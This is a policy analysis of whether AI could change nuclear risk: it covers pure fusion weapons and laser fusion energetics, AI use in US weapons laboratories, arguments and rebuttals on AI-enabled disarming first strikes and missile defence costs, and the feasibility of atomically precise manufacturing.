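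The usual measure of success, target gain, is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. The record shot had a target gain of 4.13. But the laser wastes most of the electricity it uses. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning*, a page on the laser's power supply, each shot takes nearly 330 megajoules of electrical energy, about 38 times as much as the record shot released.

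| | Energy (megajoules) | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for one shot | Nearly 330 | 79 kilograms |
| Laser light on the target | 2.08 | 0.5 kilograms |
| Fusion energy, April 2025 record | 8.6 | 2 kilograms |
| Fusion energy possible after a planned upgrade | Over 30 | Over 7 kilograms |
| A 15-kiloton bomb, about the size of Hiroshima's | 63 million | 15,000 tonnes |

The Hiroshima bomb released about seven million times as much energy as the record shot. In April, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency that runs the weapons laboratories, approved the planned upgrade, which would raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA, 2026). Even a shot that released 30 megajoules would produce less than a tenth of the electrical energy that the lasers use today.

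Weight is just as serious a problem. The laser's power supply has 192 modules of more than 11 tons each, so it weighs over 2,100 tons, not counting the lasers, the optics or the building. The Tsar Bomba is usually said to have weighed about 27 tonnes. In 1975 the United States told other governments that laser and particle-beam fusion research should stay legal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jones and von Hippel point out that this position assumed nobody could shrink such machines enough to fit on a missile or in a bomber, an assumption that still holds half a century later.

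The total energy on the target is about the same as in half a kilogram of TNT. The machine is so large because it is hard to concentrate that energy on a very small target within billionths of a second. The machine also damages itself. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) lists increased damage to the optics among the facility's problems, and Livermore has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes the equipment. Size and weight would matter in a weapon, but wear would not, because a weapon would have to work only once.

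Better targets can raise the yield without a larger laser. The Russian report describes an experiment in which changing only the capsule's shell produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable experiment. AI is well suited to searching for such improvements. But even a capsule with ten times the yield would release only as much energy as about 20 kilograms of TNT, and the laser would be as heavy as before.

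### Smaller devices, and forty years of failure

Jones and von Hippel were more concerned about experiments that squeeze fusion fuel with high explosives or magnetic fields than about lasers. These methods might one day fit into something portable. So far the results have been tiny. The best explosive-driven experiments that Russian weapons laboratories reported in 1992 released fusion energy equivalent to about 60 milligrams of TNT. The output would have to increase about 17 million times to match one ton of TNT.

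They also made a preliminary estimate of how one such method might perform as a weapon. The method appeared to have little advantage over ordinary explosive for blast damage, but it might have some potential as a very small neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. A fusion yield of one ton would give people in the open a lethal dose out to 200–400 metres. Such a weapon would be terrible in a crowded city, but it could not come near the damage of a nuclear war.

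Other physicists doubted that even this much would work. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the Second World War, was sceptical that the experiments would lead to weapons, but in 1997 he still asked President Clinton not to fund work on new designs such as pure fusion. Richard Garwin, another veteran weapons physicist, said the prospects for damaging explosions did "not look promising with high-explosive assembly". He still wanted the treaty to forbid such explosions, but suggested allowing experiments that released a tiny amount of fusion energy.

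The US government's record supports the sceptics. According to the Wikipedia article that Aird and Aldred quote, the United States spent "many millions of dollars" on pure fusion weapons between 1952 and 1992 without measurable success. In 1998 the Department of Energy declared that the country had no such weapon and that "no credible design" had resulted from the investment.

This is good evidence that there is no easy route, since some of the world's most experienced weapons designers tried, but it is weaker evidence that no route exists. Aird and Aldred note that "many millions" is a small sum by American military standards, so the effort may not have been very thorough. They also quote a claim, which they did not verify, that Russia may be interested in low-yield pure fusion weapons. There is no public sign that anybody has succeeded.

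### Tritium would be another bottleneck

Pure fusion would also replace one scarce material with another, tritium. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium hardly occurs in nature, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Jones and von Hippel report that Kidder proposed banning tritium from these experiments because deuterium is unlikely to ignite in them without it.

Almost all tritium comes from nuclear reactors, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. A newcomer pursuing pure fusion weapons would probably need a reactor if it wanted its own supply. Reactors are conspicuous, inspectors already watch them, and they could produce plutonium instead.

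Tritium, however, is a weaker barrier than uranium or plutonium. A weapon would need much less of it, and the IAEA does not apply safeguards to it, although exporting countries control its sale. Nuclear-armed states already make tritium for their weapons. If fusion power became a large industry, its plants would have to breed and handle far more tritium than exists today.

That industry is now attracting large investments. In August 2026 Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and NNSA signed an agreement to collaborate with it. Private fusion companies want cheap, reliable, stationary machines. They have no reason to make one small enough to drop from an aircraft, but they will train people and develop components that a weapons programme could use.

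### How weapons laboratories use AI

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have already adopted general-purpose AI. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers at all three laboratories share the machine. OpenAI has since released far more capable models. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that Venado was supporting research on how plutonium ages, which bears on whether old warheads still work.

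Livermore describes a project closer to design work. A Livermore-led team from all three laboratories has built the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) to help design laser fusion targets. In a demonstration, a human designer gave MADA a hand-drawn diagram and a request in ordinary English. Its language model turned these into input for a physics simulation, ran thousands of variations on a supercomputer and produced a new target design. Livermore calls the system "semi-autonomous".

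A more mundane project may affect the pace of experiments just as much. Livermore and Amazon Web Services have built a search tool for 22 years of the laser facility's problem logs, which contain more than 98,000 entries. It searches by meaning rather than exact words, so technicians can find out how their predecessors dealt with a similar fault.

In these examples, AI saves skilled people time. None involves a new type of weapon or a new physical effect, though laboratories doing classified work would be unlikely to announce one.

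### Faster simulation and new physics

A simulation calculates what should happen from known equations and measurements of how materials behave. AI can prepare simulations, run many of them and pick out promising results. Researchers can also train a neural network on the output to predict the results of new simulations much faster than the original program could calculate them. This speeds up the search through possible designs, but it does not correct the physics in the program, and a network trained on simulated results will also learn the program's mistakes.

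Livermore's record shot shows that results depend heavily on factors outside the simulation. It produced 8.6 megajoules, up from 5 in an earlier shot with nearly the same design. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light, so a design tool would not have found it.

Data on nuclear weapons themselves are scarce and old. Pierce Corden, writing in 2013, counted just over 2,000 nuclear tests worldwide. The United States carried out about half of them and stopped in 1992. By contrast, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, which biologists had published in a common format. Nuclear test records are secret, come from rival countries and reflect the instruments of their time. Many also describe variations on similar designs.

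A model trained on such records might do well at questions that lie between past tests, such as how a slightly altered warhead would perform. It would be much less reliable for designs unlike those already tested. Pure fusion weapons are the extreme case because there is no known successful test.

Laboratory experiments can fill some of the gaps. In October 2025 Livermore exposed small samples of weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons from a fusion experiment, to see how a warhead's core would withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The laboratory only recently became able to measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme pressure. If such basic properties are still hard to measure, even a more capable AI cannot simply find them in existing data.

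The lack of test data would hold back an AI scientist less than it holds back a model trained on past results. An AI scientist could reason from established physics, notice where simulations were unreliable and propose experiments to check them. Researchers would still have to run the experiments, and laser shots need time on a facility that is under repair. A full-scale test of a new weapon would probably reveal the programme to the world. It would also violate the test ban, which allows no yield from fission or fusion explosions, as the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* explains.

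### Cheaper material and automated factories

AI could have a larger effect on the production of ordinary nuclear weapons. Enrichment has already had one large improvement, when gas centrifuges replaced an older method that used many times more electricity and needed enormous buildings. Centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide, and they made it easier for Pakistan to acquire the bomb. Another improvement on that scale would ease the bottleneck without requiring new weapon physics.

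AI might help engineers find such an improvement, or help a state that already has centrifuges to run them better. It would not supply uranium, specialised parts or a site that satellites cannot see. Intelligence agencies could also use better AI to search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant.

The United States and Russia have large stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium left from the Cold War, so factory capacity would limit their warhead production before a shortage of material did. Martin doubts that AI could soon automate warhead production because the work is complex and hazardous. But the hazard is also a reason to automate it. Capable robots would be especially useful where people must work behind shielding or in sealed boxes, and a nuclear power has the money to try them.

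The table gives Aird and Aldred's ratings of several of these possibilities. The "importance" rating assumes the development happens, and the "likelihood" rating combines how probable it is with how soon it might come.

| Development | Importance | Likelihood or closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Pure fusion bombs | Medium | Medium/low |
| AI-assisted production or design | Medium/high | Medium/low |
| More accurate nuclear weapons | Medium | Medium |
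| Hypersonic missiles and glide vehicles | Medium/low | Medium/high |

The ratings come from work that Aird began in 2021 and the pair finished in rough form in 2022, before most of the progress that put AI systems into the weapons laboratories. The likelihood of AI-assisted production should probably be rated higher now. There is less reason to raise the rating for pure fusion. At the end of 2022, NIF first got more energy out of a target than the lasers put in, but a portable weapon is hardly any closer.

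Aird and Aldred say they had not looked into how AI would make production cheaper. They suggest that, at the extreme, transformative AI could affect arsenals as much as atomically precise manufacturing might, allowing states to build thousands or even millions of warheads. But they also note that some nuclear powers could already build many more warheads than they have and choose not to, so lower costs might not change their plans. That argument is weak for countries such as North Korea and Pakistan, which may be building about as fast as their economies allow.

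### Missiles that are more accurate or harder to track

AI could improve delivery vehicles sooner than warheads, because states can test missiles openly and collect data from every flight. The best-known new delivery vehicles are hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Ordinary intercontinental missiles are faster, but a hypersonic glider can manoeuvre on the way, which makes its path and target harder to predict. The United States, Russia and China have all tested hypersonic weapons, and did not need advanced AI to do so.

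Greater accuracy could make nuclear war more or less dangerous. A more accurate missile can destroy the same target with a smaller warhead, which would mean less fallout and probably less soot. Aird guesses, with low confidence, that more accurate weapons would reduce the overall risk. Critics reply that they could make nuclear war more likely to start, because leaders may be more willing to use a weapon that seems limited, or may come to believe that they could destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos.

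### Who would benefit most

Established nuclear powers have the most to gain from AI. They already have the fissile material, test records, laboratories and legal freedom to work on warheads. AI could plausibly help them shorten design studies, improve missiles and, with better robots, speed up production. Faster production would matter most for human survival because it could lead to much larger arsenals.

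A state without nuclear weapons would gain less. AI could make up for a shortage of experienced engineers and help the state avoid mistakes that delayed earlier programmes. But the state would still need an enrichment plant or a reactor, and several years without being stopped. A real advance in enrichment would help it much more than advice on bomb design.

Terrorists and other non-state groups would usually gain the least from AI, because they lack plants to make fissile material and territory in which to hide them. Pure fusion weapons would not help them either, as long as building one requires a national laboratory. A group that stole or bought fissile material would be an exception, because its remaining problem would be technical, and an AI system that answered its questions could provide the help it lacked. Theft of even a small quantity of uranium or plutonium would then be more dangerous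 than it is today.

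## Could AI make a disarming nuclear first strike possible?

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its hidden weapons, strike accurately, and shoot down any weapons that survive. AI could help with all of this, but it is unlikely to give one great power good reason to be confident of success against another that has a few years to adapt. Fear of such a strike could still be dangerous, because it may lead governments to build more weapons or prepare to launch at the first sign of attack.

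### What an attacker would have to do

Besides submarines, large nuclear powers have missiles in underground silos. The silos' locations are known, but the missiles can launch within minutes. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide during a crisis. Bombers are easy to destroy at their airfields but much harder to stop once they have taken off.

An attacker would have to deal with all of these in one operation, as Pimpale explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. His list comes down to five military tasks:

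1. Find the enemy's missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
2. Find the mobile launchers and keep track of them for long enough to hit them.
3. Destroy the silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
4. Do this before the enemy can launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive and are on their way back.

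He adds a political requirement, which is that leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Surprise would make the tasks much easier. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets within ten minutes. In peacetime the missile trucks sit in their garrisons, so the only hidden weapons are those on the few submarines at sea. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale therefore considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible kind. Several branches of the armed forces would still have to prepare for months, and if the enemy noticed, it would disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea.

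### Accuracy, sensors and the Cold War precedent

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued well before the recent progress in AI that technology favoured the attacker. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they wrote that deterrence had long depended on whole arsenals being impossible to destroy in one strike, and that weapons were becoming harder to hide and protect. They recommended that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid reducing its own.

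States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, in concrete silos for example, or by hiding them. According to the abstract of a talk Lieber gave at King's College London, leaps in accuracy have made hardening less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing has done the same to hiding.

The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving a missile's average miss distance helps as much as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press's work to suggest that a future strike with small, accurate warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions.

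In a 2006 study that Pimpale summarises, Lieber and Press calculated that a surprise disarming attack by the United States on Russia would require 2,890 warheads for 799 aiming points, since hard targets such as silos need more than one each. The United States now deploys far fewer warheads, although better accuracy would reduce the number needed.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy laid microphones on the seabed there and sent its own submarines to follow the ones it heard. Longer-range missiles later allowed the Soviet fleet to stay in defended waters near home, but a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his forces still knew where the submarines were.

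The United States has probably lost its Cold War ability to find enemy submarines reliably. A retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that it could not count on finding even China's submarines at the start of a crisis, and those are thought to be noisier than Russia's. The Cold War showed that submarines can become easier to find for a decade or two. But the Soviet Union responded with new missiles and new patrol areas, and the United States never used its advantage to attack.

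### Pimpale's argument that AI would make a strike affordable

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that by then AI can do most programming and almost all low-expertise office work, though it need not be superintelligent. He also assumes that either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. He treats Russia only as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry.

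His argument is mainly about money. He claims that a disarming strike is physically possible but that the satellites, sensors and interceptors it would need have cost too much. If AI did most of the design, testing and management, the leading country's costs might fall about tenfold while its rival's stayed the same.

He supports this with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for making and launching rockets, which includes engineering and bought-in parts as well as physical work.

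These accounts do not by themselves support a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. Reducing them to a tenth would also require cutting the cost of making and launching the rockets by two-thirds to four-fifths, but Pimpale says his forecast does not require progress in robotics.

Pimpale expects cheaper parts to supply much of the difference. A star tracker, the camera that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing, spread over a small number of units, so large savings are plausible for specialised electronics. But he says mass production is the largest technical uncertainty, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in factory workers' experience.

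The next step concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side that relies on missile defence loses the arms race. That side wins if the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only match the missile's price, and it usually takes several interceptors to be reasonably sure of stopping one warhead.

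Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could gain nuclear primacy in two to five years, meaning it could disarm its rivals without suffering serious retaliation. He allows two to four years for a system that finds submarines and three to five for missile defence. Since he also says missile defence makes the scheme viable, the minimum on his figures looks like three years.

### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

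The most ambitious part of the plan is a constellation of space-based interceptors, satellites that each carry a small rocket to destroy a missile in flight. The rocket would hit the missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. This phase lasts only a few minutes, so an interceptor must already be close by. Satellites in low orbit never stay over one place, so most of the constellation is too far away when a missile takes off.

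The idea dates from 1987 and Brilliant Pebbles, an American programme that would have used about 10,000 interceptors. The government scaled it down and cancelled it in 1993. Pimpale assumes that 10,000 interceptors could stop one missile and that 100,000 could stop ten fired from the same place, although his shorter article mentions only "tens of thousands". He estimates that the larger constellation would cost about $20 billion. The table compares his assumptions with the current launch price he gives and the projected cost of building Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation.

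| | Pimpale's assumption | Without his expected savings |
|---|---|---|
| Launch cost per kilogram | $100 | $1,600 |
| Launching 100,000 interceptors of one tonne each | $10 billion | $160 billion |
| Building one interceptor | $100,000 | $0.9–1.5 million |
| Building 100,000 interceptors | $10 billion | $90–150 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $250–310 billion |

The United States could afford even the higher total over several years, since it spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. But neither total includes the cost of running the system or replacing satellites as they wear out and fall from orbit.

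A rival could respond by firing more missiles from one place. On Pimpale's figures, the leader would need another 10,000 interceptors, costing $2 billion, for each extra missile. A complete intercontinental missile costs perhaps $50–100 million, by the rough estimate quoted earlier for a larger arsenal. Even if a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the rival's new missiles, the rival would have spent $500 million to $1 billion for each one that survived, less than the leader would have to spend on interceptors to stop it.

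The answer depends heavily on how many interceptors it takes to stop one missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and deterrence, puts this number at just over 1,600 for one North Korean Hwasong-18. At Pimpale's prices, they would cost about $320 million, so the leader would come out ahead if its first strike had been that thorough. But the essay says a modern missile with faster-burning engines would require many times as many. AI could make each interceptor cheaper without increasing the small number that are in position to hit a missile when needed.

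### American missile defence and Golden Dome

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles. Pimpale puts each one's chance of destroying a warhead at 55 per cent. If their failures were independent, firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, but the 44 interceptors would be enough for only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent. China has no known nationwide defence, and Russia's covers only Moscow.

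Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for a much larger system that includes interceptors in space. In May 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block all of North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

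The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, also published a study of missile defence in 2025. It covered only a small number of relatively simple North Korean missiles and still described a reliable defence as a daunting challenge. It concluded that many of the hardest problems would probably remain unsolved for 15 years or more, beyond the end of Pimpale's scenario.

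These estimates leave out the savings that Pimpale expects from AI, so they do not refute him, but they show how large those savings would have to be. His $20 billion is about an eighth of the budget office's lowest figure, and it is supposed to pay for a constellation that could stop a far larger attack.

### Why hidden weapons could stay hidden

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more sceptical than Pimpale that AI could undermine deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast about global risks, they said they expect AI to help with many parts of a first strike but doubt that it would make the whole operation safe to attempt.

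Submarines are the hardest targets. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Sound travels further, but the water distorts it. Submarines are also becoming quieter while shipping makes the ocean noisier. Nuclear submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

Pimpale hopes to get around this by combining several kinds of sensor. In some conditions, satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Laser pulses from satellites might find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. AI could combine these faint signals better than people can, so the proposal makes sense as a research programme.

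The drones may be its weakest part. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that they are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate underwater. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve, as well as AI. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

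AI has a better chance of finding missile trucks, because it is good at searching large numbers of satellite images for a known shape. An attacker that could narrow the search area would need fewer warheads to cover it. But Horowitz notes that the attacker must also pass the location to its forces and wait for their weapons to arrive, and the truck may have moved by then. To be sure of success, the attacker would have to find and hit every truck across a very large country.

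The defender can often respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. AI can help too. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests that underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, or that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. In Ukraine, both armies already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

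An attacker might try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are not connected to a network, though an attacker might be able to hack the systems that carry launch orders. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. For these reasons, a cyberattack would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it.

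A country also could not test the whole plan beforehand. It could test an interceptor or practise following one submarine, but a rehearsal against the enemy's whole arsenal would look like the start of a war. It could test malicious software only on a model of the enemy's network, and the model's accuracy would depend on what its spies had learned. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and would be risking the country's cities if it had not.

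### Why 98 per cent is not enough

Suppose that 200 warheads survive the first strike and the enemy launches them all. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If the defence stops each warhead with probability p, and every interception is independent, the chance that none gets through is

P(none gets through) = p^200.

If the defence has a 98 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that none gets through is only about 2 per cent, and on average four warheads reach their targets. For a 90 per cent chance that none gets through, the defence would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

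Cheap interceptors could achieve this in theory. If each had a 55 per cent chance of success, ten for every warhead would be enough, or 2,000 in all. An American interceptor now costs $70 million, so 2,000 would cost $140 billion. Pimpale expects that with AI's help each would cost $3 million, or $6 billion in all, not counting silos. He puts the cost of a silo at $21 million and doubts that AI would reduce it much, so several interceptors would have to share each silo.

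This calculation is weak because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. In practice they would share software, sensors and designers, so a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the others. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a fault that disabled them all, no number of extra interceptors could raise the chance of complete success above 95 per cent. Using several kinds of defence would help, and Pimpale proposes combining ground-based interceptors, space-based interceptors and lasers. But nobody would know how well they worked together until a real attack.

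Strategists disagree about how many surviving enemy weapons an attacker could tolerate. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons would mean little if the other 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. For China, which has 620 warheads, that 10 per cent would be 62. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similar view, that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack.

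The opposing view, called damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In peacetime, a government still has little reason to attack, because it can keep all its cities by doing nothing. But if leaders were convinced the enemy was about to fire, even an imperfect first strike might look better than waiting.

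### Does deterrence only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal can hold off a more advanced rival, but only for a while. It holds that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had obtained a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI might produce a lead of that size within a few years. A nuclear state without comparable AI could not use the time its weapons gained, and would eventually lose its independence.

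Winter-Levy accepts that this depends on relative speed. If AI helps an attacker faster than the target can adapt, the target will at times be vulnerable. The target may not notice, because a country could secretly improve how it analyses the satellite pictures and intercepted signals it already has, without building anything.

However, the lead would have to last until the weapons were built. Pimpale estimates that American AI is currently seven months ahead of China's, but he thinks the weapons would take at least two years to build. Unless the lead grew, about seven months into the project China would have AI as good as the system the United States started with, and the weapons would still be more than a year from completion. Pimpale thinks the lead may grow as AI starts to improve itself and governments guard their secrets more closely, but he is unsure which country would be ahead.

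The hardware for such a strike would also be much harder to hide. A country could conceal a breakthrough in image analysis, but not 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale says that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a surprise attack. A rival that saw the interceptors going up would have years to disperse its missiles, build decoys or produce more warheads. These measures do not require AI as good as the leader's, so a country does not have to win the AI race to keep its deterrent.

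*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* itself concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. It considers Russia more vulnerable in the long run, mainly because Russia's economy would become insignificant and its political system might then collapse, as the Soviet Union's did. This is a much weaker claim than saying Russia's weapons would stop working. Winter-Levy's counterexample is North Korea, which the United States and South Korea struggle to coerce even though their combined economy is about a thousand times larger than North Korea's.

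The argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible is strongest for the smallest nuclear powers as targets, because they have few warheads and few ways to launch them. A strike on one of these countries could become feasible decades before one on Russia or China. Disarming any nuclear power would also be easier if AI progress were so fast that rivals had months rather than years to respond. Even then, as Winter-Levy points out, armed forces would need time to test new systems and learn to use them.

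### How fear alone could raise the danger

Pimpale expects governments to react before the leading country has finished building anything. A government that feels threatened may build more warheads, shorten the time it allows for decisions, threaten its rival's satellites or try to sabotage its rival's AI. Each step could make the country harder to disarm but also make its rivals feel less safe.

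Some of this is already happening, for reasons that go beyond AI. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025, and could have 1,000 by 2030. China has also built early-warning radars and satellites, and a Chinese military document accepts launching on warning. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike may have been one reason. In 2024 Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information that a massive attack was crossing its border. American policy also permits launch on warning, although an official said in 1997 that the United States would wait for explosions before retaliating.

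Launch on warning makes missiles in silos harder to destroy, but it leaves little time to discover a mistake. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at night that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If leaders believed that enemy missiles could arrive in ten minutes, they would have less time to find out that a warning was false.

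Winter-Levy warns that attempts to protect weapons can also cause accidents. Drivers who move missile trucks faster are more likely to crash. A submarine that communicates less is harder to find but harder to call back. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, so more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

The most extreme response would be to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Accounts differ, but most say the system passes launch authority to surviving officers rather than firing without anyone's approval. Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The Modern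 War Institute notes that some American analysts want the United States to build a similar system that uses AI, and asks whether Golden Dome might push other countries to do the same.

Horowitz expects a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate to determine how much it automates nuclear decisions. A country that expects to be disarmed may accept the risk of trusting an unproven machine, while one that feels secure has little reason to. Machine learning is particularly poorly suited to early warning because there has never been a large nuclear attack to learn from, so developers would have to train the system on simulations. Officers who came to rely on the system might also be less willing than Petrov was to overrule a warning.

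There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Horowitz notes that armed forces want weapons that work and do not like to give up control of them. Better software might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But a person who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in control, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that countries have no agreed definition of human control and no way to check whether others maintain it.

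### What this could mean for human survival

A failed strike is the most direct way this could lead to a global catastrophe. The attacker might fire hundreds or thousands of warheads at military targets, many far from cities. The enemy would have fewer weapons left and would probably aim them at cities, where they would do the most harm to people and start the fires that could cause nuclear winter. The attacker might then use its remaining weapons on the enemy's cities. Pimpale's hope that a strike could kill only tens of thousands of people therefore depends on nearly everything going right.

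Most researchers expect some people to survive even a full nuclear war, so a failed strike would be more a risk factor for extinction than a likely cause of it. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, think AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of armed drones. But they define a global catastrophe as anything that kills at least a million people across several regions, which is far less severe than extinction.

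A state that could no longer rely on its missiles might build salted bombs, which are designed for heavy fallout, and threaten to set them off on its own territory, where no missile defence could stop them. Pimpale thinks that this might deter an attacker, though most of the fallout would land on the country that built them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could instead threaten to cause nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile in a remote place. The remote location weakens this threat, because a desert or an Arctic island has little to burn.

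A successful strike could also threaten humanity's future by giving one state lasting control over all the others. Goldstein and Salib write that the only country left with nuclear weapons could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Pimpale points out that a state might not even have to attack, since its rivals might give in if it showed openly that resistance was hopeless.

Whether dominance on that scale would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on how long it lasted. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it did not use that position to rule the world. A future monopoly could last much longer, because the satellites and AI that had found every hidden weapon could also be used to detect attempts to build new ones. If a dictatorship held that monopoly, people in other countries might have no way to regain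 their freedom.

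## Is the technology behind nanoweapons physically possible?

No known law of physics rules out atomically precise manufacturing (APM), and living cells already build themselves with molecular machines. But nobody knows whether engineers could use much stiffer materials to build a factory that works quickly and reliably enough to be useful. In some of the most advanced experiments so far, published in 2026, researchers placed 18 carbon atoms in a chosen pattern, while a kilogram of carbon contains about 50 trillion trillion atoms.

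### What counts as APM

Most of what people call nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The US government's definition of nanotechnology covers work on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), including materials such as carbon nanotubes. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes such work from APM because none of it lets people program a machine to build large objects out of molecules.

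The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler's machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen point, a process called mechanosynthesis.

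The smallest machines would build parts such as gears and bearings a few atoms at a time. Conveyors would carry these parts to slightly larger machines, which would join them into bigger parts, and so on until the last machines assembled something as large as a laptop. Drexler calls this system a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who tried to develop one, described a device that might sit on a desk and turn simple gases such as propane into diamond-like products.

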